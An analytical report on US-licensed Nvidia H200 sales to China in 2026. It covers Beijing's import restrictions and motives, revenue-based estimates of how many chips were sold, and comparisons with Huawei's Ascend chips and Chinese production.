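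Trump was less clear about whether he had raised the subject with Xi. He first said that it "didn't come up" and then that it did, adding that "something could happen on that". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes the contradiction and objects to the American account as a whole. It argues that the account "risks mistaking effect for cause" because US officials blame Chinese buyers while glossing over the effect of American licensing, procedures and security reviews.

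The American review was slow and Nvidia resisted its terms, so Beijing was not the only obstacle when Lutnick testified in the spring. Reuters reported after the hearing that disagreements in both countries were holding up shipments. The American explanation fits the summer much better. By then, about ten companies had US licenses, and the number of chips that entered the mainland depended mainly on the NDRC.

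### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

Lutnick and Trump were probably right that Beijing mainly wanted to protect its chip industry. It reportedly made buyers justify each foreign chip, tied imports to domestic purchases and let more in when local factories fell behind, as a government would if it wanted to protect its chipmakers without leaving its AI companies short of chips. In 2025 it had also told data centers to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers. Beijing began advising against the H20 in September 2024, before the American ban, the revenue deal and Lutnick's remark about addiction, so none of those can have been the original cause.

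Protection also helps explain why Beijing was stricter with the H20 than with the more powerful H200. Huawei and others could roughly match the H20 by the time it came back on sale, so every H20 a Chinese company bought was a sale a Chinese chipmaker might have made. But their chips were still far behind the H200. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post in July that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power in the near term. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who called the limited imports a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a shortage for training advanced models and buy time for Chinese chipmakers.

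The Hong Kong condition also fits this explanation. Chips there can train models but are less convenient for serving hundreds of millions of mainland users, partly because Chinese law restricts sending personal data across the border. That leaves the mainland's data centers, and most of the growth in everyday AI use, to domestic suppliers.

Protection doesn't easily explain the government's policy reversals, because the gap between Chinese supply and demand can't have opened in late January, closed by spring and opened again in July. Lee's account of rival camps explains them better, with approvals going through when the camp worried about the shortage prevailed and then stalling over the conditions.

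Chinese officials have not publicly given protection as their reason. Asked about the July decision, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said only that China had been consistent in its position on US chip exports and opposed the "weaponisation of technological and economic issues". Admitting to an import quota would make it harder for China to complain about American trade barriers.

### Tracking and shutdown

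The CAC's statement about the H20 combined two quite different features, tracking and remote shutdown. Tracking is technically simple. The chip responds to a coded message from a server in a known place, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Remote shutdown would require the chip to accept an outside command, or to stop working unless it regularly received authorization to continue.

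The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act also included tracking. Neither calls for a shutdown switch. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports that Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as in line with international practice, but he spoke of what would follow if the H20 "really" had backdoor risks.

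Beijing's later conduct suggests that it did not consider the danger very great, at least outside government. Regulators approved 400,000 H200s for three of the country's most important internet companies, which they would hardly have done if they believed Washington could switch the chips off. Moving the chips to Hong Kong wouldn't protect them, since a shutdown command would work there too. Tracking threatens a licensed buyer less than it does a smuggler, because the exporter has to describe the buyer's site to BIS anyway. The fear of hidden features best explains the especially strong warnings about state and security work, where even a small risk may be unacceptable.

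Beijing also had reason to worry that Washington could cut off the supply of chips. In April 2025 Washington had cut off the H20 by requiring a license for new exports, without affecting chips already in China. A company that builds its data centers around Nvidia runs that risk even if the hardware is secure. The Fudan scholars wrote that China was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it saw as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure". Aidan Powers-Riggs, a China analyst at CSIS, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so relying on them would also make China more dependent on the island.

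### The American conditions

The Fudan scholars gave the fullest Chinese objection to the terms of the offer. They wrote that accepting the terms could look to Beijing like letting the United States continue extracting value from China's computing infrastructure and recognizing its authority over the rules of the supply chain. They described the 25% as a share of revenue, but it is legally a tariff on the importer. Their objection still applies because Nvidia can pass the cost on. The tariff on a chip declared at $27,000 is $6,750.

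They also said that sending the chips through the United States for testing had increased Chinese fears of tampering. These fears have some basis. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe American intelligence officers intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing surveillance tools before sending them on. A laboratory that checks a sample of H200s for speed isn't installing such tools, but a Chinese security official would notice that every chip spends time in the United States.

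But the conditions can't have been decisive. Beijing blocked the H20 even though it did not have to pass through an American laboratory. The chips that reached ByteDance and Tencent in the summer came under the same January rule in force all spring, so Beijing was willing to accept the American terms for a limited number of chips. The conditions more likely slowed a reluctant government and gave its security hawks a better argument.

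### Holding out for Blackwell

When Chinese customs turned the H200 away in January, Reuters listed bargaining with Washington as one possible motive. Beijing had halted purchases of the H20, and four months later Trump offered the H200, a better chip. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably have thought that refusing again might bring an offer of Blackwell.

But there is little sign that Beijing pursued this plan. The commerce ministry had denied asking even for the H20. Nvidia campaigned most openly for Blackwell, and its finance chief said in August 2025 that the company was still urging Washington to approve Blackwell for China. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia was developing a weakened Blackwell chip for Chinese customers. If Beijing had been holding out for a better Nvidia chip, it would also have had less reason to make companies buy Chinese chips alongside the H200.

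The timing also counts against the idea that Beijing refused the chips to gain leverage. Beijing began letting H200s in during the summer, only weeks before Xi went to Washington, when continuing to refuse them would have been most useful. The small shipments could have been a goodwill gesture, and the two leaders may have discussed Blackwell in private. If China did ask for Blackwell, it did not get it, and in November Trump ruled out selling it.

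## What China bought

Chinese companies bought some H200s before Lutnick spoke on September 2 and probably many more in the weeks after. Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence because misstating revenue breaks securities law, while most other reports of deliveries come from unnamed sources or from officials defending a policy. But Nvidia publishes its accounts only once a quarter, and it reports sales in dollars rather than the number of chips sold.

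Nvidia's quarters also don't match calendar quarters. The results it published on August 26 cover the three months to July 26, and its November 17 results cover the three months to October 25. Lutnick spoke in the sixth of the later quarter's 13 weeks.

### Deliveries from April to August

On April 22 Lutnick told senators that China had bought no H200s. Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary* notes that in March Nvidia had reportedly moved production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its new Rubin chips. Nvidia seems to have stopped planning for large Chinese demand by then, though it still had enough H200s in stock to supply several big customers.

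In mid-May The Next Web reported that Nvidia had not shipped any chips. By mid-July Kessler had told Congress that a very small quantity had arrived, and Li had called deliveries "negligible". The first shipments therefore probably left between those dates. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) also places them in the quarter that ended on July 26.

In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) put Hopper shipments to China at less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data center revenue, or less than $890 million. At $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported in December, that would be fewer than 33,000 H200s.

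Nvidia had given largely the same account as Lutnick in a report it filed a week before his remark. It said that its American licenses covered "small amounts" of H200s for particular customers, that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and that Nvidia had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments".

The filing also shows that the delay led Nvidia to take a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need. A year earlier it had taken a $4.5 billion charge on the H20. The H200 charge was probably so much smaller because customers elsewhere also buy that chip, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it.

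Nvidia was paying the 25% tariff out of its own profit. It told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers and did not expect to. The Fudan scholars' complaint about the tariff therefore had less force in practice.

### The quarter in which Lutnick spoke

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, told analysts on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China in the quarter to October 25. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report of the call. These sales had at least doubled from the previous quarter and made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue.

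In August, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter, assuming no data center computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and sales to China account for a little under a third of the difference.

Whether $2.4 billion looks large depends on the comparison. Nvidia told investors in November 2023, just after Washington tightened its limits, that China and a few other restricted destinations had accounted for 20% to 25% of data center revenue. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, when the license requirement stopped the trade. By November 2025 it had made only about $50 million from the H20 under the licenses that followed, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's filing.

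| Quarter ended | Sales to China, in billions | Data center revenue, in billions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $2.9 to $3.6, including other restricted destinations | $14.5 | 20% to 25% |
| April 2025 | $4.6 (H20 only) | $39.1 | 12% |
| October 2025 | about $0.05 (H20 only) | $51.2 | 0.1% |
| July 2026 | under $0.9 (Hopper) | $89.0 | under 1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 (Hopper) | $107.6 | 2.2% |

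Nvidia's dollar sales to China had recovered to about half their level just before the H20 ban, and were not very far below their level in late 2023. China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen to around a tenth of what it had been, mostly because sales elsewhere had grown so much. $2.4 billion would pay for a very large data center, though an investor could reasonably consider it negligible next to Nvidia's total revenue.

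The figure leaves out a good deal of Chinese spending on Nvidia's products, such as gaming cards and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is still a better guide to the H200 offer than Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by country, which is based on where the direct customer has its headquarters. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys H200s and builds them into servers for ByteDance, that breakdown counts the sale as Taiwanese.

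### An estimate of the number of chips

Lutnick's claim was about whether China had taken up the offer, so the sales need comparing with the number of chips Washington had licensed. Dividing the revenue by the reported price gives

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

License records from May show approval for at most 579,868 Nvidia chips. Chinese buyers took an estimated 89,000 in the quarter, about 15% of that number. This was less than 5% of the more than two million H200s they had reportedly ordered by December 2025, though those orders were probably inflated. But it was nearly half of the limit Beijing was reportedly considering in July, a total below 200,000 for all companies.

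The price is the largest uncertainty. Reuters reported $27,000 before the January rules came out, and Nvidia may have given discounts later to clear its stock, or charged small buyers more.

| Price per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion | Share of licensed Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | 15% |
| $35,000 | 69,000 | 12% |
| $40,000 | 60,000 | 10% |

The tariff doesn't change the calculation, because Nvidia counts tariffs as a cost, not a deduction from revenue. If the chips' declared value at the American border equaled their selling price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million on the quarter's sales.

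"Hopper data center products" also covers more than "H200 chips". Nvidia sells many of its processors on boards that hold eight, and the total may include other hardware. If a tenth of the money paid for anything besides the chips, the estimate would fall to 80,000 chips.

The number of chips could be higher if the total includes Hopper chips other than the H200. Nvidia had held licenses for the H20 since 2025, and the H20 costs much less than the H200, so any H20s in the total would mean more chips but less computing power. There were probably few H20s, because Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying them, and Nvidia said its gains in the quarter to July from H20s it had already written off were insignificant. The older H100 also qualified for a license, but Nvidia mentions only the H200 in its account of licensed shipments to China.

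The number of licensed chips is uncertain too. BIS had approved more buyers by July, which would put the share below 15%. The offer also included AMD's chips, and the number of those China bought can't be estimated from Nvidia's revenue. A fair estimate is that China bought between 60,000 and 120,000 Nvidia chips in the quarter, or roughly 10% to 20% of the licensed chips.

### Sales in a quarter when chips were reportedly stuck

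Some reports from the middle of that quarter seem to contradict these sales. On September 19, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s that Washington had licensed, and the headline said that "no chips shipped". Stan had written three weeks earlier that Nvidia had begun shipping the H200s, so the headline was wrong if it meant the whole year. The article's evidence on deliveries also dates from May and July, before ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 chips each.

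Mainland customs officers could still have been turning chips away, as claimed, even if Nvidia sold a large number to China. Chips that went to Hong Kong, as Beijing preferred, would not have passed through mainland customs, and Nvidia presumably counts them as sales to China.

Hong Kong probably could not have put all of them to use quickly. About 89,000 H200s would need some 110 megawatts before cooling, a lot for a city that is short of data centers. Some of the chips may have gone to the mainland under individual approvals, and others may have sat idle for lack of data center capacity.

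A sale can also appear in Nvidia's accounts before the chips reach the company that will use them. Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Lenovo and generally records the revenue when those companies take control of the goods. The server maker then has to build the machines, deliver them and get them through customs. A chip that Nvidia sold in September might not have reached Tencent until November.

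Nvidia's accounts don't break the quarter down by month, so the shipping dates have to be inferred. The best clue is the company's August forecast, published a month into the quarter. If Nvidia had already sold a billion dollars' worth of chips to China by then, it would have had good reason to mention China. That suggests most of the $2.4 billion came after August 26, and quite possibly after Lutnick's remark.

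The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent fit this timing. At $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $540 million, or 0.6% of data center revenue in the quarter to July, which is within the "less than 1%" that Nvidia reported. Nvidia may have recorded those sales in July, even though the Financial Times did not report the deliveries until August 18. The inference isn't certain, because the forecast had a margin of about plus or minus $2.2 billion and Nvidia could have left some known Chinese sales out of it. Beijing may also have let more chips through around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in late September, but there is no direct evidence of this.

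### Nvidia's halt in November

Nvidia disclosed the $2.4 billion and the end of the trade on the same day. It was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, and its forecast included no more licensed sales of them, according to Deccan Chronicle and Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) for Fox Business. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion for the quarter ending January 31, 2027, with no data center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

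That forecast would be weak evidence by itself, since Nvidia had made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips. The statement that Nvidia had stopped shipping is much stronger.

Nvidia's explanation was vague. Harvey Jones, the new chair of its board, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This could refer to Washington, Beijing or both.

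The American government does not seem to have ordered the halt. Both news reports describe it as coming despite American approval. The rules the Commerce Department had issued the day before did not cover licensed H200 sales to China itself, and Bessent saw no need for further limits on them.

Beijing may have stopped approving imports, as it had in the spring. Or Nvidia may have decided that the sales were no longer worth the political trouble while Congress was considering new restrictions and senators were citing allegations about smuggled chips. Jones's remark makes the second explanation slightly more likely, because Nvidia had directly blamed the Chinese government in August and could have done so again. Nvidia would also have lost little revenue by stopping, since China accounted for 2.2% of its data center revenue and American customers were waiting for newer chips.

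If Beijing caused the halt, that supports Lutnick's claim by adding further evidence that China did not want the offer. But if Nvidia stopped on its own, the lack of sales afterward is not evidence of what China wanted.

In the weeks that followed, neither Trump nor Huang, by then back as chief executive, pushed publicly for the sales to resume.

### Whether China ignored the offer

Lutnick's claim on September 2 that the Chinese "haven't really taken it up" was close to right, at least in the wording IANS reported. Nvidia had told investors much the same a week earlier. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000 chips between them. Nvidia had shipped at most 33,000 H200s before July 27, and if its sales had been spread evenly over the quarter, it would have shipped roughly 37,000 more by September 2. Even that total of 70,000 is about 12% of the Nvidia chips in the May licenses, and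 the August forecast suggests the real number was lower.

The blunter version in the Korean press, that the Chinese "did not buy the chips", was already false. Lutnick should have been able to find this out, because every licensed H200 passed through the United States and the exporter had to record its departure with the Census Bureau, which is part of his department. He may well have known about the summer's deliveries, which would explain why he said "really".

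Chinese companies placed large orders within weeks of Trump's announcement, and the Chinese government spent months deciding how many of the chips to let in. The word "ignored" in Prokerala's headline is therefore inaccurate for any point in that period.

Even the milder claim is hard to defend for the quarter as a whole. Chinese buyers spent $2.4 billion in three months on a chip that Lutnick presented as unwanted, and may have used up nearly half of what Beijing was prepared to allow. He also treated the offer as finished at about the time sales were starting. By late October, it would have been more accurate to say that Chinese companies had bought perhaps one in six of the Nvidia chips Washington had licensed, and that their own government was the main reason they had not bought more.

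## How much the chips would add, and whether sales slow Chinese chipmakers

Chinese companies bought about 89,000 H200s in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and Washington had licensed several times as many. Opponents of the sales think these numbers matter because China makes so few AI chips of its own. Supporters think each sale takes business and experience away from Huawei. The claim about scarcity can be checked reasonably well because several research groups have estimated Chinese output. There is much less evidence for the claim about Huawei, which depends on what would have happened under other policies.

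### The H200 and its Chinese rivals

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The 910C was its best chip in 2025. In 2026 it began making the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. The TPP figures for the 950 are calculated from the speeds Epoch AI lists.

| Chip | TPP | Memory, in gigabytes | Memory speed, in terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
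| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |

By TPP, an H200 equals about 1.3 of Huawei's 910C chips or two of its newer 950 chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, took the unusual decline from the 910C to the 950 as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips inside China. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made much of the silicon in the 910C, while the 950 relies far more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

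The 950DT's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, so it should trail the H200 by less when answering users than when training a model. Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory and aimed it at reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in performance. That can't be right for arithmetic, because the H100 and H200 are equally fast and the 950PR is about half as fast.

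The 910C also performs worse than its specifications suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is nearly 80% of the H100's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format that the 910C does not support directly.

Other Chinese designs are much weaker. Based on the figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an average Cambricon chip has about 26% of the H100's arithmetic speed, an average Alibaba chip about 15% (roughly the same as the H20) and an average Baidu chip about 13%.

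In December 2025 McGuire wrote that Huawei would have nothing to match the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in the last quarter of 2027. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gave the same date. In September 2026 Huawei scheduled the training version, the 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, says this version will arrive three quarters early. If it doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei plans, its TPP will be about 16,000, just above the H200's. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) gives it 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice the H200's. The H200 may therefore lose its technical lead within months, although Huawei could still take much longer to make the new chip in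 large numbers.

### Linking many weaker chips

The largest AI models don't fit on one chip, and no single chip could train one in a reasonable time. Developers split the model and its data among many chips, which pass intermediate results to each other. With a fast enough network, a large group of weak chips can do the work of a smaller group of strong ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's 910C chips, performs roughly 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips.

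CloudMatrix needs nearly four times as much power to do this, according to Tom's Hardware, so each calculation takes more than twice as much electricity. The penalty is smaller at one working data center. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power and older Ascend chips equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, compared with about 1.25 for an H200 in an ordinary eight-chip server.

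China can probably supply the extra electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States, according to Brookings. The energy gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips may also be shrinking. In Cunningham's model, the 950DT uses about as much energy to generate each piece of text as Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip, and roughly a third as much as the 910C.

Linking more chips together makes a system harder to keep running. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each module is another part that can fail. If every chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, a group of 72 would get through the day without a failure 99.3% of the time, a group of 384 would do so 96.2% of the time, and a group of 8,192, the size of the system Huawei planned to ship in late 2026,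 would do so 44% of the time. During training, one failure can stop the whole group until engineers restart it from a saved copy.

The distance between chips also affects performance. In the NVL72, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't build a network like that for 8,192 chips, so distant chips have to share links that may be congested, and the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbors. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip has about five times the raw arithmetic speed of a 950DT but does eight to ten times as much useful work in training. By that estimate, Huawei's chips lose up to half of their performance relative to Nvidia's in the largest training jobs.

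### Why China can't simply make more

A chip manufacturer prints many copies of a circuit on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. If defects fall at random, the yield shrinks exponentially as dies get larger:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies with an area of 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies with an area of 800 square millimeters would.

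The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones. Each 950 is about two-thirds as powerful as a 910C, but Huawei would still get roughly twice as much compute from a wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but the example shows why Huawei might choose to make a weaker chip.

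Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does on the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. But SMIC probably isn't the tightest limit on the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, which would be able to make at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025.

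The scarcer part is HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect around the start of 2025, and a 910C needs eight. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, which has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei got around the shortage in the 950PR by using memory that is probably related to the kind in ordinary phones, which is why that chip's memory is so slow.

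### Estimates of Chinese output in 2026

AI chips differ too much in computing power to compare by number alone, so analysts often convert them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one H100 equivalent because it improves on the H100 only in memory.

The lower estimates of Chinese output come from early in the year. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), averaged two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 910C chips, assuming that HBM would limit production. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a planned successor. The average was equivalent to 390,000 H200s. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), said that a million H200s would raise the compute installed in China in 2026 by 250%, which implies domestic output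 equivalent to about 400,000 H200s. In March, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that up to a million licensed chips would be about four times Chinese production, which implies production of about 250,000.

McGuire's median case had Huawei making a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and his high case doubled that. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports a JP Morgan forecast of 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei, enough for roughly 400,000 of the 910C.

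Epoch AI later made a more detailed estimate. It added up the chips that each source of memory could support and got 1.5 million Ascends, the same number The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

| Estimate | Output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, March | about 250,000 (implied) | All of China |
| CNAS | 390,000 | All of China |
| CFR | about 400,000 (implied) | All of China |
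| McGuire, median case | about 650,000 | Huawei |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | Huawei |
| McGuire, high case | about 1.3 million | Huawei |

Epoch AI's figure is higher than the early ones largely because of Huawei's 950PR, a chip that needs no HBM. Epoch AI counts 750,000 of them, which supply about 43% of the compute. Another 43% comes from chips with foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and about 14% from chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei could make that many 950PRs again in 2027, but the foreign memory will be much harder to replace. If it used only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extreme of Epoch AI's range.

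American officials have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese chip production. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone had made 800,000, many with foreign parts. According to a Bloomberg report cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, the H200 decision drew on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. Three million would equal about 2.4 million H100s, nearly three times Epoch AI's figure. If that estimate helped persuade the White House that Huawei was catching up, the White House was relying on a serious overcount.

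### What the H200s would add

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, China would make about 1.1 million in total.

The quarter's estimated 89,000 H200s convert into Ascend 950s by their TPP:

89,000 × 15,832 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 176,000 Ascend 950s

As a share of Chinese output for the year, that is

89,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 8%

One quarter of H200 sales therefore gave China about a month's worth of its own production. The H200s equal about 10% of Huawei's output by arithmetic performance (TPP) and about 11% by memory speed.

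| H200s | Number | Equivalent in Ascend 950s | Share of Chinese output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter to October, estimated | 89,000 | 176,000 | 8% |
| Licensed by May, at most | 579,868 | 1.15 million | 53% |
| Allowed by the volume cap, on CNAS's estimate | 890,000 | 1.76 million | 81% |
| Ordered by December 2025 | 2 million | 3.96 million | 182% |

CNAS's figure includes AMD's chips, converted to H200 equivalents. CNAS assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s worldwide, 85% of them for use in the United States, and halved the American total, as the January rule requires. IFP assumed a 75% American share and got about 817,000 chips, though it allowed for as many as a million.

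CNAS wrote that the cap would give China more than twice its own output for the year. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of that output, the cap equals about ten months of production. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the main question was whether China got a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. It had received perhaps 120,000 by late October, and the number was that low mostly because of Beijing.

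Larger sales would have narrowed the United States' lead in AI compute. The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how well American companies used Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028.

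The quarter's H200s would add about 3% to the computing power China could already access. ChinaTalk estimates that total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 900,000 came from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports and 450,000 from smuggling, and Chinese companies rented the remaining million or so abroad.

But a modest number of good chips in one place is enough for a large training run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations and 33 days. On the same assumptions about efficiency, 10,000 H200s using 8-bit arithmetic could do it in about four weeks. ByteDance and Tencent had each received that many H200s by August.

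Making new H200s for China can also reduce the United States' supply of compute. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so making four H200s could mean making three fewer B200s. IFP calculates that American customers would then lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This applies only when memory is short and Nvidia makes new H200s. The company had about half a million H200s in stock in 2026, so the autumn's sales probably displaced few Blackwell chips.

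### Chinese chipmakers' sales as Nvidia's fell

Nvidia's AI chip sales in China have fallen as Huawei's have grown. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in China in 2024, but its licensed sales there in 2026 came to at most $3.3 billion by late October. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. The research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia's share had fallen to zero by spring, according to Tom's Hardware, but later sales raised it.

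It is tempting to conclude that Huawei grew because Nvidia was gone. But Huawei's sales can't exceed either what customers want or what it can make:

sales = the smaller of demand and production

If customers want two million chips and Huawei can make only one and a half million, an Nvidia shipment of 100,000 eases the shortage without reducing Huawei's sales. Demand probably did exceed Huawei's supply in 2026. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up, even as H200s were arriving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese chips had long been competitive on cost but available only in smaller quantities.

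The 2025 bans also had little effect on Huawei's production that year. Huawei made many of its chips from TSMC dies and Korean memory that it had acquired before Washington blocked the H20 in April. That ban may still have affected who bought the chips and what they paid.

The Institute for Progress concluded that H200 sales would add to China's supply and do little to slow its chipmakers, partly because Beijing could sustain demand for domestic chips by ordering companies to buy them. An extreme example is the reported condition in January that buyers take Nvidia and Chinese chips in a 70 to 30 ratio. Under that rule, a company that bought more H200s would have had to buy more Chinese chips too.

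*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the earlier American ban gave Beijing what it wanted, because Chinese leaders would rather have companies buy domestic chips even if they are worse. This supports the view that bans help Huawei, but it also limits what lifting them can achieve, because if Beijing wants a protected market, it can replace an American ban with its own, as it did with the H20.

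Over time, Nvidia's sales in China could still hurt Huawei by forcing it to cut prices. Investors might also put less money into Chinese factories, and developers might stop improving Huawei's software. Investors showed no sign of losing interest in the summer of 2026. Shares in the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July, the month Beijing began letting in some Nvidia H200s, and ByteDance then signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. However, a worldwide memory shortage would have made CXMT attractive regardless of Nvidia's sales.

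H200 sales to China might also lead Huawei to export more chips. CFR suggests that they would make Chinese chips less necessary at home and free some for data centers overseas. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei can't meet demand at home, so it is unlikely to export many chips soon.

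### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said V4 would run on its Ascend 950 systems, and Reuters later reported that V4 was partly trained on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei hardware but failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Huawei did not say which stage of training used its chips. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic and constant communication among chips. In later training, the model often generates many answers and another program scores them, which is closer to the work of serving ordinary users.

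DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells, according to a leaked transcript of the meeting. Cunningham finds the ratio reasonable for serving users but too generous for pre-training. That many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, but this doesn't establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. HardverFokusz.hu reported in a September headline that DeepSeek had bought 160,000 Huawei chips. A headline is weak evidence, but if it is correct, DeepSeek bought more than a tenth of the year's Ascend chips.

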